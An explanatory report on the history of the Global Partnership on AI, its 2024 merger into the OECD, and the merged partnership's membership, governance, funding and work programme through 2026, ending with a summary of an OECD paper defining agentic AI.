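# The Integration of the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD in 2024

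## What was GPAI, and why did its members merge it with the OECD's AI work?

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in June 2020 to bring governments and AI experts together on practical projects. GPAI had its own ministerial council, experts and budget, but its secretariat was based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, which ran a separate AI policy programme. In July 2024, GPAI's members merged it with that programme in a single "integrated partnership", which kept the GPAI name.

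The OECD is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. Its staff collect data and compare national policies, and its members adopt common standards, many of them non-binding. In May 2019 they adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Half of the text covers how those who build and use AI should behave. They should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, keep systems robust and safe, and answer for how the systems work. The other half advises governments on research funding, data and infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Every later member of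 GPAI accepted either the Recommendation or the same principles copied word for word into GPAI's own rules, so the two bodies already shared the same principles when they merged in 2024.

### From an international panel to a partnership

GPAI's founders had planned something more ambitious. In June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an international group to study AI, and that December they published a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to United Nations University's *AI Global Governance*, they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. The IPCC had given negotiators an agreed set of facts, and its work had informed the Paris Agreement. AI seemed similar because its course and consequences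 were just as uncertain.

The plan gave experts considerable influence. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request to "guide AI policy development". An outline from the French government went further, with participating countries committing to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. This fell far short of binding governments, but it would have given them a standing duty to respond to the experts' findings.

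Canada chaired the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2018, and France chaired it in 2019 (Explore AI Ethics, 2020). The two founders used those years to recruit other members. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019), in May 2019 they had expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union, but the list did not include the United States.

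American officials feared that the panel would be used to promote regulation. Omaar (2020), in *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, described the worry that European allies would push for aggressive rules without clear evidence of harm. By May 2020 the US government had changed its mind. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons in a story that Manufacturing Business Technology ran as *US Joins International AI Panel*. The first was China, whose companies he accused of trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance. The second was that the negotiators had narrowed the project. Kratsios said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

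Andrew Wyckoff, who formerly directed the OECD's science and technology work, writes in the Brookings essay *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that the new name was itself an American condition, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The United States also favoured placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the partnership's foundation. The essay is the fullest outside account of GPAI's troubles, though it dates both G7 presidencies a year too early.

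On 28 May 2020, the G7's technology ministers agreed to launch GPAI. On 15 June, its fifteen founding members issued a statement, which the UK Government published as *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They described their purpose as bridging "the gap between theory and practice on AI" and no longer mentioned guiding policy.

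### How the original GPAI worked

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes its highest body as a Council of ministers or their deputies, which set the direction and made the final decisions on membership. Below it, a Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives drew up work plans. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), revised in November of that year, the Council met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level, when it was called the "Executive Council". If a member objected to a proposal, it was normally decided by a two-thirds majority.

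The Multistakeholder Experts Group did the substantive work. Its 100 to 150 members came from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. They served as individuals, without pay, for about six to eight hours a month. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Science|Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, co-chaired the responsible AI group, and that the founders hoped his appointment would give the new body immediate standing.

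Two separate staffs served this structure. The Secretariat at the OECD supported the ministers and the Steering Committee by preparing meetings, handling membership applications and keeping the accounts. The 2022 rules limited its role in the experts' work to administration and procedure, and excluded "any technical or substantive aspects". National centres, each funded by its own country, supported the experts. CEIMIA, in Montreal, served the Experts Group as a whole and the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computing research institute Inria, served the other two groups. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo, at its communications research institute, NICT.

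The OECD hosted GPAI but did not run its research. Every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity and that its opinions were not the OECD's. The OECD was a permanent observer on GPAI's governing bodies and was invited to each working group, partly to avoid duplicating work.

### Why it ran into trouble

GPAI's membership nearly doubled in four years, reaching 29 by March 2024, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité* (2025). New members included Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Wyckoff calls this growth its most demonstrable success, but attributes GPAI's difficulties to two countries' control over the work, unstable funding and a mission that the participants never agreed on.

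The division of staff led to trouble over control. Wyckoff writes that Canada and France had welcomed the legal and administrative convenience of the OECD but had really envisioned an independent institution under their own leadership. Their centres organised the working groups and convened the Experts Group. Research institutes in other countries and the OECD's own analysts had no clear way to contribute, and other member governments came to see GPAI as belonging to its founders.

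GPAI's formal rules only partly fit this account. Every member had a seat on the Executive Council, which approved each project, decided which centre would serve which working group, and could give the centres "substantive guidance and direction". Any member could block a significant collaboration that a centre planned with an outside funder. The Council could also assign a project to a national AI institute in another country. Formally, then, Canada and France could not set the agenda alone. But they had the people who did the daily work, which probably gave them more influence in a body of part-time volunteers than a vote three times a year did. The rules date from 2022, and the members may have written some of them in response to the complaints Wyckoff describes.

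Money was short partly because of the same design. A government that wanted to fund a working group had to pay the Canadian or French centre that supported it. Wyckoff considers it nearly impossible for one government to give money to another in this way. Paying an international organisation is much easier, since it has established rules for receiving and accounting for contributions from many states. GPAI's rules allowed the centres to accept outside contributions, so the obstacle was the paying governments' own practice. The members evidently knew of the problem. In 2022 they provided for a common pool of seed money for projects, which the Secretariat at the OECD would hold, though they still had to work out the procedures.

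The Secretariat's own funding was small and uncertain. To attract members, the founders had implied that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. By 2022 the rules called for equal shares, committed before the start of each year, but payments remained formally voluntary. Wyckoff blames this uncertainty for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. Each member's contribution to the Secretariat was EUR 54 000 in 2024, or about EUR 1.6 million in total if all 29 members paid in full. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. This comparison somewhat understates GPAI's resources, because Canada, France and Japan also paid for their own centres, but that money depended on three national budgets.

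Wyckoff thinks the dispute over GPAI's mission did the most damage. Experts joined expecting to make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking, an expectation the 2018 mandate supported. The United States and some large European countries held from the outset that policy should be made by officials with formal mandates, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical technical tools for carrying out policies that others had agreed. Their view prevailed in GPAI's *Terms of Reference*, under which it was to work on applying AI and implementing the principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

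According to Wyckoff, this left experts frustrated and produced few useful outputs. Meanwhile the OECD, with help from ONE AI, its own network of outside specialists, produced the kind of practical material that governments had wanted from GPAI. It published a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and began to define and track AI incidents and to assemble a catalogue of tools for problems such as bias in training data. The OECD attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect.

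There are few outside assessments of GPAI, and Wyckoff is not a neutral source, because he was a senior official at the OECD, which this account presents most favourably. The claim about GPAI's mission is still strong, because the 2018 mandate, Kratsios's 2020 remarks and the 2022 rules show the mission narrowing step by step. GPAI's own funding rules support the claim about money. The claim about control depends more on Wyckoff's account.

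The members' public statements are too diplomatic to settle the question, but they contain some hints. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted in New Delhi that December, ministers promised to make GPAI's outputs more visible and help get them adopted, and they praised efforts to bring members and experts closer together. The promises suggest that visibility and adoption were falling short. Ministers still had high ambitions for GPAI, however. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) quotes India's minister of state for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, telling reporters that the declaration would put GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI".

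### The decision to merge

An expiring agreement, rather than any of these weaknesses, forced a decision in 2024. The Secretariat's place at the OECD depended on a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. The members negotiated over a replacement during 2023 but failed to agree, so they settled for a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to find a lasting arrangement. The Secretariat did not explain why the negotiations failed in GPAI's concept note (2024), which set out the merger on 26 June 2024 and is the main record of how the members reached it.

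At the December summit they also accepted their chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. A merger was not yet the declared aim, and in the same week the ministers reaffirmed their dedication to "strengthening GPAI's independent and unique identity". The working group, which initially had 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it presented two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

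The concept note covers the option of leaving the OECD in a single line, but GPAI's existing arrangements show what leaving would have involved. GPAI's members had made no legally binding commitments, and the partnership relied on the OECD to house its staff and administer its money. Outside the OECD, it would have needed another host and probably a new agreement on hosting and funding. The members had just spent a year failing to conclude such an agreement, and they would have had less than four months to make the new arrangements. They would also have kept paying for a separate secretariat, while those in the OECD paid for its AI programme as well.

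In return, GPAI would have kept its independence, its two-thirds votes and its freedom from OECD procedure. This mattered to governments that had pledged three months earlier to protect GPAI's identity, and perhaps most to members outside the OECD, such as India. But the option would have left Wyckoff's three problems largely unsolved. With the governance structure unchanged, the national centres would still have run the working groups and the experts would still have had no part in policy. A secretariat without OECD backing would hardly have been easier to fund.

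The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. It asked the working group to draft a detailed proposal based on four priorities, which were that the new body should keep GPAI's identity and brand, include countries broadly, serve its members, and make it easy to work with experts, including the national centres. The Secretariat's reasons for the choice, as given in the concept note, were mostly administrative. Replacing two overlapping secretariats with one would reduce costs and duplication, and because the money would move under existing OECD rules, nobody would need to negotiate another memorandum.

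The remaining talks were about safeguards. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the proposal on condition that the drafters clarify the role of the national centres. A revised text followed on 7 June. One member, which the concept note does not name, then asked for more precise wording on control of the budget and on the equal standing of OECD and non-OECD members. The Executive Council agreed the final clarifications on 26 June and sent the text to ministers for written approval. Ministers had until 28 June to respond, and silence counted as consent. The extended hosting arrangement expired on 30 June.

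Ministers met in New Delhi and by video link on 3 July, and India's Jitin Prasada chaired the meeting. India's Press Information Bureau, in *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), announced a consensus on GPAI's future and presented it as proof of "India's leadership in the global AI discourse". In GPAI's New Delhi Declaration (2024), the ministers recalled their pledge of the previous December to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The declaration also announced the integrated partnership with the OECD, in which all 44 OECD and GPAI countries would take part on an equal footing.

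## Who belongs to the merged partnership, who decides and who pays?

The ministers annexed the concept note to the New Delhi Declaration, and it still serves as the partnership's rulebook. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* refers readers to it for the full details of the structure. But the Secretariat wrote it as a proposal, mostly in the conditional, so only later records can show which parts the members have put into practice.

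### Members

Before the merger, GPAI had 29 members: the European Union and 28 countries. Of these countries, 22 also belonged to the OECD and six did not (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). In July 2024, the merger added the OECD's other 16 members, among them Chile, Norway and Switzerland, but no countries from outside the OECD. This raised the number of countries from 28 to 44, which the OECD counts as its own 38 members plus the six. The new count leaves out the EU, which takes part under the protocol that governs its role in the OECD.

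In the Belgrade declaration of December 2024 (GPAI, 2024), ministers confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and looked forward to welcoming new members, "including developing and emerging economies". The first new members were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, which joined in February 2026 and brought the total to 46.

The concept note left the entry conditions largely open. It required the consensus of all members and gave one example of a condition, adherence to the OECD Recommendation on AI. The OECD now lists three conditions, which a new member must "meet and sustain":

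- The country adheres to the Recommendation, and so commits itself to the values in it.
- It demonstrates "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and internationally.
- It shows that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the work.

The conditions for joining include a commitment to pay annual dues of EUR 20 000. A country applies by writing to the Secretariat, which does a preliminary review and may then invite the country to complete a form. The applicant may attend meetings while the members consider its case. If the members agree by consensus to admit it, the country and the OECD exchange letters.

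The first condition is stricter for newcomers than it was for some existing members. In a report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) listed eight non-OECD countries that had adhered to it by December 2023. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among them because they had instead accepted the copy of the principles in GPAI's rules. The list included Malta, as well as four countries that remain outside GPAI (Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine).

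Countries can also take part without joining, as the concept note allows the Council to invite non-members to discuss particular themes at ministerial level. Romania's digital minister addressed a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris at France's invitation, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*.

Malta's admission was uncontroversial. In *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), the country's Ministry for the Economy credited the digital regulator's groundwork and said membership would bring access to global expertise and help AI start-ups.

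### Saudi Arabia and the human rights condition

Saudi Arabia met the first condition in June 2025, when it adhered to the Recommendation. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) lists the policies behind the government's claim to leadership in responsible AI, including guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, a personal data protection law, and a centre for AI ethics in Riyadh under UNESCO. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* (2026) reports a statement by Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the country's data and AI authority, after it joined GPAI. He said that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world for contributions to the OECD's AI policy database, with more than 60 policies submitted. The ranking measures how much a government has reported, which is little evidence of how it treats people.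 Alghamdi also hoped to extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East.

GPAI's members have given only general reasons for the admission. In a statement on the Council meeting of 20 February 2026 (GPAI, 2026), the co-chairs presented the two new members as evidence of growing interest. They wrote that enlargement "on the basis of shared values" would bring in diverse regional perspectives. They did not explain how Saudi Arabia had met the second condition.

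The country's human rights record makes that a serious omission. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, which covers 2025, reports that the authorities continued to imprison people for peaceful expression, including social media posts, and in June executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser after a secret trial. Human Rights Watch had earlier accused the authorities of invasive surveillance of civil society at home and abroad. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives the country 25 points out of 100 for internet freedom, one of the lowest scores in the world.

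Before Saudi Arabia was admitted to GPAI, Computer Weekly reported that Freedom House had accused it and other autocracies of using the chairs of international forums to "normalise" surveillance and censorship. Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. Human Rights Watch says UN officials later removed a recording of its workshop on the misuse of cybercrime laws and replaced it with a version that left out remarks about Saudi abuses. Saudi Arabia is a member of GPAI but has not chaired it, so the parallel is only partial. None of these organisations was writing about GPAI, and Saudi Arabia's admission has attracted little public comment.

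The second condition requires a government's AI policy work to be grounded in human rights, at home as well as abroad. Saudi Arabia has done plenty of AI policy work. But the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers privacy and freedom of expression under its principle on human rights and democratic values, and a government that imprisons people for what they post online is hard to reconcile with that principle. The members probably read the condition narrowly, as being about policy work alone, or gave more weight to having a first Arab member. Neither the concept note nor the OECD's list of conditions includes a procedure for checking whether members still meet the conditions.

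### The governing bodies

The concept note divides the work among four bodies.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members, with stakeholders as observers | Approves reports, the work programme, the budget and new members |
| Steering Group | Some member countries, the EU and stakeholders | Prepares proposals for the Plenary, without deciding them |
| Council | Ministers of all members, with senior stakeholders | Gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
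| Secretariat | OECD staff | Convenes meetings, drafts documents and carries out the work programme |

"Stakeholders" here means representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, together with the three national centres and the co-chairs of the expert working groups. They may speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions. They may also propose projects and other agenda items in the Steering Group, which was to meet about once a month, but only governments decide what the partnership does and publishes.

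The Plenary holds most of the power. It meets twice a year and decides by consensus, either at a meeting or in writing between meetings. The original GPAI could normally settle a disagreement by a two-thirds vote, which the six members from outside the OECD were too few to block even together. Under consensus, any member, from inside or outside the OECD, can block a decision and hold up the work.

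According to the summary record from GPAI (2025), delegates had negotiated the declaration before the Belgrade Council meeting of 4 December 2024. When someone at the meeting suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the chair kept to the negotiated text because the members were "not fully aligned" on the addition. Five months earlier, ministers of the then smaller GPAI had reaffirmed their commitment to that Recommendation in their New Delhi declaration. One delegation also needed more time for approval at home, so the Belgrade declaration could not take effect at the meeting.

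The list of confirmed delegations at Belgrade includes the EU and 36 of the 44 member countries, among them all six that are not in the OECD. Six of the eight missing countries had joined GPAI only through the merger. The list also includes representatives of business, trade unions and the technical community, but none from civil society.

Under the concept note, the GPAI Council would meet every year and ministers would issue a statement or declaration. Slovakia planned a meeting in Bratislava in November 2025, with a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes a high-level AI summit and two education meetings in the city that week but does not mention a GPAI Council. When the GPAI Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, the outcome was a summary by its two co-chairs, which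 is easier to produce than a declaration because ministers do not have to agree on every line.

The same country or pair of countries chairs the Plenary, the Steering Group and the Council. The concept note paired India with Slovakia for the rest of 2024. Serbia and Slovakia followed in 2025, and South Korea and Singapore in 2026, as IANS reported in *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Each pair had one OECD member and one non-member. No rule requires such a mix after the transition, so it is one of the better signs that members take equal footing seriously.

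The first Steering Group combined GPAI's old Steering Committee with the bureau of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), the committee of government delegates that oversaw the OECD's AI work. Counting those that sat on both bodies only once, the group had 15 countries and the EU. Only two of the countries, India and Serbia, were outside the OECD, but this was close to non-OECD countries' share of the whole membership.

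### Experts and national centres

The partnership has a single expert community below its governing bodies. The members formed it by merging GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had four working groups, with the OECD's network, ONE AI, which had six groups on subjects such as AI incidents, computing power and climate, and risk and accountability. OECD members and partner countries had nominated most of ONE AI's experts, and OECD staff had added others to fill gaps in expertise and regional balance. The merged community keeps this model. Any member of the partnership may nominate experts, the Secretariat may invite more, and experts have no fixed end to their terms. The OECD now reports over 500 experts.

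The merger of the two networks may be less complete than the concept note suggests. The OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts*, an advertisement for AI policy staff that closed in August 2025, still uses the old name for ONE AI and its expert groups, though this text could be left over from an earlier vacancy.

The new work programme includes policy analysis and guidance, so experts from the old GPAI can now contribute to the policy work that many of them had wanted to do. But they advise at the invitation of governments and the Secretariat, and the Plenary decides whether to publish what they help to write.

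The three national centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo no longer control the expert groups, which the Secretariat now coordinates. Each centre has a seat in the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary, and may propose and lead practical projects. The concept note calls them Expert Support Centres, but the OECD now calls them Centres of the GPAI Expert Community. Other members may also designate national AI institutes to take part, and these institutes can run projects in their own regions with a centre's help.

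### A report and a centre's own project

Under the concept note, the Secretariat begins a report by drafting an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the agreed work programme. It presents the outline to the Steering Group for comment, revises it if necessary, and takes it to the Plenary. It then writes the full text, again consulting the experts, and submits it to the Plenary. Members may either ask for changes or approve the report and "declassify" it, the OECD's term for releasing a document to the public. The report then appears on a GPAI webpage hosted by the OECD, with both organisations' logos.

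The OECD's staff now write the drafts and the OECD publishes the reports under its name, which reverses the old division of work. Governments see each report at least twice before publication, which should make it more useful to them but also gives every member a chance to soften inconvenient findings.

The members have less control over other kinds of work. The Plenary can comment on a new database before it goes live, but the concept note does not require formal approval. The Secretariat need only inform the Plenary about a workshop and send it a summary afterwards.

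A centre that wants to run a project outside the work programme sends the members a concept note through the Secretariat. The members have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of GPAI's name, but the note does not need their approval. The project receives no money from the partnership's budget and must use a separate "affiliated brand", with its own logo and colours, so that readers do not mistake it for work the Plenary has approved. The Plenary must review and approve the result before it can carry the full GPAI brand.

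The Tokyo centre has used this second route. In May 2025 it held a "GPAI-associated" workshop where more than 170 people developed project ideas on open-source AI, multilingual data and other topics. According to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), these ideas would inform preparations for the next Plenary, so a centre's independent work can still enter the official programme. In the same article, the OECD also calls the event the "GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop". Outsiders may miss the distinction because the OECD's own website does not apply it consistently.

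### Who pays

Under the concept note, the Secretariat's money comes mainly from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme. All OECD countries already contribute to that budget and pay no separate GPAI fee. Members that do not contribute to it, such as India, pay EUR 20 000 a year, down from EUR 54 000.

The fees bring in very little, so the OECD's budget funds the Secretariat. Six paying members yield EUR 120 000 a year, and adding Malta and Saudi Arabia brings the total to EUR 160 000. The larger sum is about a tenth of what the old contributions would have raised if all 29 members had paid in full. It would cover little more than the basic salaries of two junior analysts, at the EUR 5 902 a month that the OECD advertised in 2025.

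The new arrangement should give the staff steadier funding than the old voluntary contributions did. But each member's bill fell by more than the merger saved, because the fall comes partly from ending duplication between the two secretariats and partly from moving GPAI's costs into a budget that OECD countries were already financing. Other costs stay outside that budget. The country that chairs the Council normally pays for its meeting, Canada, France and Japan still fund their own centres, and members may make voluntary contributions to particular projects.

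### The limits of equal footing

The concept note defines equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership, including the work programme, all decisions and the admission of new members. Equal footing has practical effect because members decide by consensus, so Senegal can block a decision as easily as the United States can.

The members also promised to open the Secretariat's jobs to nationals of every member country, and the OECD has acted on this. In 2023, an OECD vacancy for an AI analyst (*Technical Analyst*, 2023) was open only to nationals of OECD countries. By 2025, the OECD was inviting nationals of "OECD or GPAI member countries" to apply for its AI policy posts.

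The OECD's own members have authority over the partnership. GPAI operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. Its members can agree their own working methods by consensus, but only within a framework that the eight members outside the OECD had no part in writing.

All the partnership's members approve its budget, including the fee for countries outside the OECD, so India could block an increase in its own dues. But the partnership's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD countries adopt. If OECD countries decided to spend less on AI, the eight members outside the OECD could object in the Plenary but would have no vote on the final decision, even though the partnership depends on that money.

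OECD countries also control the AI Recommendation, the standard on which GPAI is based. The OECD's council, which is separate from GPAI's, adopted the Recommendation and revised it in 2023 and 2024. AIGO still exists alongside GPAI, and the OECD has given it the task of developing guidance on the Recommendation and helping to report on how countries apply it. Some countries outside the OECD can take part in AIGO, and under the concept note they would not pay a second fee to do so. But OECD governments decide whether to change the principles that every new member of GPAI must accept.

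## What have the partnership and the OECD's AI division done since 2024?

Governments make the final decisions on GPAI's official work, but OECD staff do most of it. These staff work in the Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies (the AI division), which acts as GPAI's Secretariat and also runs the OECD's own AI programme. The division is part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, whose deputy director, Audrey Plonk, oversees digital policy. Her portfolio also includes data flows, online safety and connectivity, according to the OECD's *Audrey Plonk*.

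Karine Perset was acting head of the division during the merged partnership's early months. She reported to ministers in Belgrade in December 2024 and still had the title in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026. The OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* lists her previous post as chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations. She had earlier worked on AI policy at MIT. Perset is now deputy head and oversees GPAI, the expert network and the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, according to the OECD's *Karine Perset*. She had the same duties as acting head, so the new appointment probably changed little about members' daily dealings with the Secretariat.

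The Observatory is the division's public website, launched by the OECD in 2020. The OECD now calls it the "primary vector" for putting the AI Principles into practice, for GPAI's members as well as its own. The site has a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries, a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy, a monitor of AI incidents, and an index of countries' progress in applying the OECD Recommendation. Much of what GPAI's ministers now list as the partnership's work appears there, including some tools that are older than the merger.

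### A slow start in Paris and Belgrade

The first Plenary met at the OECD in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, and the experts met the next day. Much of the public detail about the Plenaries comes from NICT, the Japanese research institute that houses the Tokyo centre. The Secretariat's draft work programme for 2025 contained about 20 projects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). Members did not approve it, because some OECD countries, which NICT does not name, had concerns about the timetable and the procedure for adopting the plan. The delay to the new body's first major decision therefore came from OECD countries, not from the non-OECD countries for which one member had sought firmer guarantees of equal standing during the merger talks.

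Because of the delay, Perset could give ministers only a preliminary outline of the 2025 projects at the Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December. The Belgrade declaration, which GPAI published after every delegation had obtained approval at home, promised further analysis on many subjects, including employment, intellectual property, biotechnology, sustainable agriculture and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. It set no deadlines, targets or budgets for this work.

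Some members resisted citing UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation, but GPAI's record does not identify them or include their reasons. A UNESCO representative attended the meeting, and the chair stressed that GPAI would continue working with UNESCO. One delegation also stated in writing that it understood the declaration's references to gender as defined in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court.

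Confusion over the name continued after the ministers confirmed it as GPAI. NICT's account of the first Plenary refers to "GPAI 2.0", and the institute was still using that label six months after Belgrade.

Members met in Paris from 10 to 12 June 2025 to review the progress of the work programme, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025), and the Secretariat told them that it was preparing to launch a project on agentic AI. It is unclear when members finally approved the 2025 plan or how many times they met. NICT counted the June meeting as the second Plenary and the November 2025 meeting as the fourth, so either members held another Plenary in between or one of these numbers is wrong.

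### The missing Bratislava summit

In May 2025, Slovakia told its EU partners in a note to the Council of the EU that GPAI and the OECD had completed their procedures. By then it had a fairly detailed plan for a ministerial summit in Bratislava. Sessions on the first day, 25 November, would cover computing power, energy and cooling, and those on the second would cover investment, safety, agriculture and jobs. The planned declaration would welcome GPAI's recent work and give direction for 2026.

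Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD held a different event that week, a three-day forum on AI and education at Bratislava Castle with participants from more than 40 countries, as the broadcaster STVR reported in *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Cedefop links the forum to the 25th anniversary of Slovakia's accession to the OECD. The ministry of investments, regional development and informatisation had been responsible for the GPAI summit. Michal Ilko, a senior official there, had presented the right to host the summit as the result of successful negotiations, according to ITAPA's *Opening speech*, an undated summary of a Slovak technology conference.

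No GPAI declaration followed. The most recent entry in the OECD's official list, *GPAI Declarations*, is the Belgrade declaration. GPAI's officials did meet that month, but in Paris, for the Plenary from 12 to 14 November. They discussed the proposed work programme for 2026. NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) does not mention a ministerial summit due less than two weeks later.

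The ministerial meeting therefore seems to have been dropped from the Bratislava programme between late May and mid-November. Neither Slovakia nor the OECD appears to have explained why. One plausible reason is that ministers did not want to travel to both Bratislava and the much larger AI summit that India was to host in February 2026. A dispute over the text of the declaration is also possible, but there is no direct evidence of one. Either way, officials prepared the 2026 work programme without the ministerial guidance that Slovakia had planned.

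### New Delhi and the 2026 meetings

The Council next met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after its Belgrade meeting. The OECD now describes the Council as meeting "regularly", although the concept note had provided for annual meetings.

India's electronics ministry hosted the meeting alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, chaired it. The chairs reported in their summary (GPAI, 2026) that ministers had praised GPAI for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development". This is the partnership's own view of itself, and the chairs gave no example of a policy that had changed as a result.

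The summary is more useful as a guide to the work programme. It lists these key projects:

- expanding the Observatory's policy database and adding live data on computing capacity and AI investment
- making the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct easier to use, and persuading more organisations to take part
- continuing to analyse new developments such as agentic AI
- adding open-source tools to the catalogue for trustworthy AI, partly as a contribution to the Indian summit's "Trusted AI Commons"
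- developing an AI policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside GPAI
- studying the effects of AI on agriculture and other priority sectors.

The policy database and the catalogue were OECD projects before the merger, and the Hiroshima work started in the G7.

The fifth Plenary followed in Paris from 9 to 11 June 2026. Members heard progress reports on what NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026) calls the "2025-2026 Workplan", which suggests that they had combined the two annual programmes. NICT describes presentations and discussions but no decisions. The next Plenary is due in December 2026, when members are to discuss projects for 2027. *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* (2026) announces an OECD expert session on 8 December about how to test, certify and monitor AI systems.

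### Defining agentic AI

The agentic AI project is the clearest example of work the merged partnership planned from the beginning. It was in the draft programme at the first Plenary, and the Secretariat, an expert group and the Tokyo centre have carried it out together. It has produced two OECD working papers.

In February 2026, the OECD released *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the AI division. They compared 18 sources to find out what people mean by "AI agent" and "agentic AI", two terms that companies often use interchangeably. In the paper's usage, an AI agent is a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, uses tools when needed, and adapts as conditions change. Agentic AI generally means several such agents that divide up a complicated task and work on it together over a long period with little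 supervision.

All 18 sources mentioned the system's objectives and its outputs, usually in the form of actions. Only four mentioned the data it takes in. Aranda and Sugimoto also separated autonomy from agency. A thermostat is autonomous, since it works without anyone's help, but it cannot set goals or plan. They then described four levels of autonomy in action:

| Level | What the system may do |
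|---|---|
| None | Recommend an action, which only a person can take |
| Low | Propose an action and carry it out if a person approves |
| Medium | Act by itself unless a person steps in |
| High | Act without any human involvement |

These levels could help a regulator or a buyer decide who is accountable for an action. If a system needs approval for each payment, for instance, somebody has agreed to every one, but at the medium level a person may have failed to notice a payment in time.

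The paper's figures on adoption are weaker. One source counted a 920 percent rise in GitHub repositories using agentic frameworks between early 2023 and mid-2025, but the technology was so new at the start of that period that almost any growth would look dramatic. A survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, is more informative, with more than 49,000 responses. About half of those who answered used AI agents at work or planned to, while 38 percent had no such plans. About 81 percent had concerns about data security and privacy. However, programmers are not typical of the workforce, and data from 2025 age quickly in this field.

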